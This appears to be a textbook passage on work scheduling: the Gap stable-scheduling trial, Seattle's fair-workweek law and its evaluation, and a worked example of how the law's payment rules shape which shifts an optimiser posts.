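The experiment covered 28 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas. All of them posted schedules two weeks ahead and stopped using on-call shifts, which require workers to keep time free without knowing whether they will work. The researchers then randomly assigned 19 stores to adopt further practices and kept the other nine as a comparison group. The 19 stores tried to give people more consistent start and end times and the same shifts from week to week. They also offered some part-time staff a minimum of about 20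 hours a week, let workers swap shifts through an app, and added staff when extra help seemed likely to raise sales.

Over 35 weeks, median sales in the 19 stores rose by 7% relative to the comparison stores. A later analysis, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert, Williams and Pendem, 2022), puts the increase at 3.3%. It also finds that the stores used 1.8% less labour, so sales per hour of work rose by about 5.1%. Workers had more consistent shifts and slept better.

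The likely explanation is that experienced staff stayed longer and sold more. Software that counts a new recruit's hour as equal to an experienced colleague's can't account for this. In such a case, the interest left out of the objective partly matches the company's own, just as Ana's interest in rest matched the hospital's interest in saving money when her fourth night carried higher pay.

The trial can't show which of the practices produced the benefits, because the 19 stores adopted them together. It also doesn't measure the effect of two weeks' notice, since the comparison stores gave that too. A result from 28 clothing stores may not carry over to a café, where a rainy morning can keep customers away. If steadier hours had lowered sales by 3.3%, workers would still have had a case for them, but Gap would have had much less reason to listen.

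### Legislators as modellers

*Fair-workweek laws* impose scheduling rules that a company has to include in its formulation, whatever its managers prefer. San Francisco passed an early version in 2014, and Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance has applied since July 2017. The Seattle law covers hourly workers in shops and food businesses with at least 500 employees worldwide, but full-service restaurants are covered only if they also have at least 40 locations.

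Seattle's main rules are:

- Employers must post schedules 14 days ahead.
- A worker can refuse hours that the employer adds later. If she accepts them, she gets one extra hour's pay.
- If the employer cancels hours, it owes half the pay for them.
- An employer can't require a worker to open within 10 hours of closing. If she agrees to, she earns time and a half for the hours that fall inside the 10-hour gap.

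The rest rule is a hard constraint until the worker consents, and then a soft constraint with a penalty set by the city. Suppose she closes the shop at 11 p.m. and opens it at 5 a.m. Ten hours of rest would have lasted until 9 a.m., so she earns the higher rate for the first four hours of her shift. At $22 an hour, that costs the employer an extra $44 and compensates her for the lost sleep.

Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021) evaluated the law in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*. They surveyed service workers in Seattle and in other cities, before and after the law took effect, and calculated:

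```
effect = (Seattle after − Seattle before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)
```

The second bracket removes changes that would have happened anyway, assuming Seattle would otherwise have changed as much as the other cities did. If the share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 15 percentage points in Seattle and by 5 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 10 points. The researchers found that the law made schedules more predictable and stable. Workers also reported greater well-being, better sleep and more economic security. The findings rely on workers' own reports, but sleep and well-being are hard to measure from payroll records.

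Employers' groups object that such laws take flexibility away from both sides. A café can't know two weeks ahead whether a Saturday will be sunny, and a student may want an extra shift at short notice. They also warn that employers will offer fewer hours if changing a schedule costs money.

The law partly addresses the first objection. Workers can still swap shifts without triggering the extra pay, and a student can accept added hours and earn more for them.

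The warning about hours is harder to dismiss. Suppose a café will need an extra four-hour shift on Saturday with probability p, and pays $20 an hour. If it leaves the shift off the schedule and adds it when needed, the law makes the shift cost $100, for an average of 100p. If it posts the shift and cancels when trade is slow, it pays $80 when it needs the worker and $40 when it doesn't, for an average of 40 + 40p. Leaving the shift off is cheaper whenever p is below two-thirds, so a solver given these prices will keep most uncertain shifts off the posted schedule. Workers gain a schedule they can rely on, but it may contain fewer hours than they want.

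A city could change that result by raising the payment for added hours or lowering the one for cancelled hours, and each choice would favour some workers over others. Someone with a small child may care most about not having a shift cancelled after she has paid a babysitter, while someone behind on the rent may prefer that the shift be posted even if it might be cancelled. Surveys of workers can help a city decide, but they would leave out people whom the cafés never hired because of the law.
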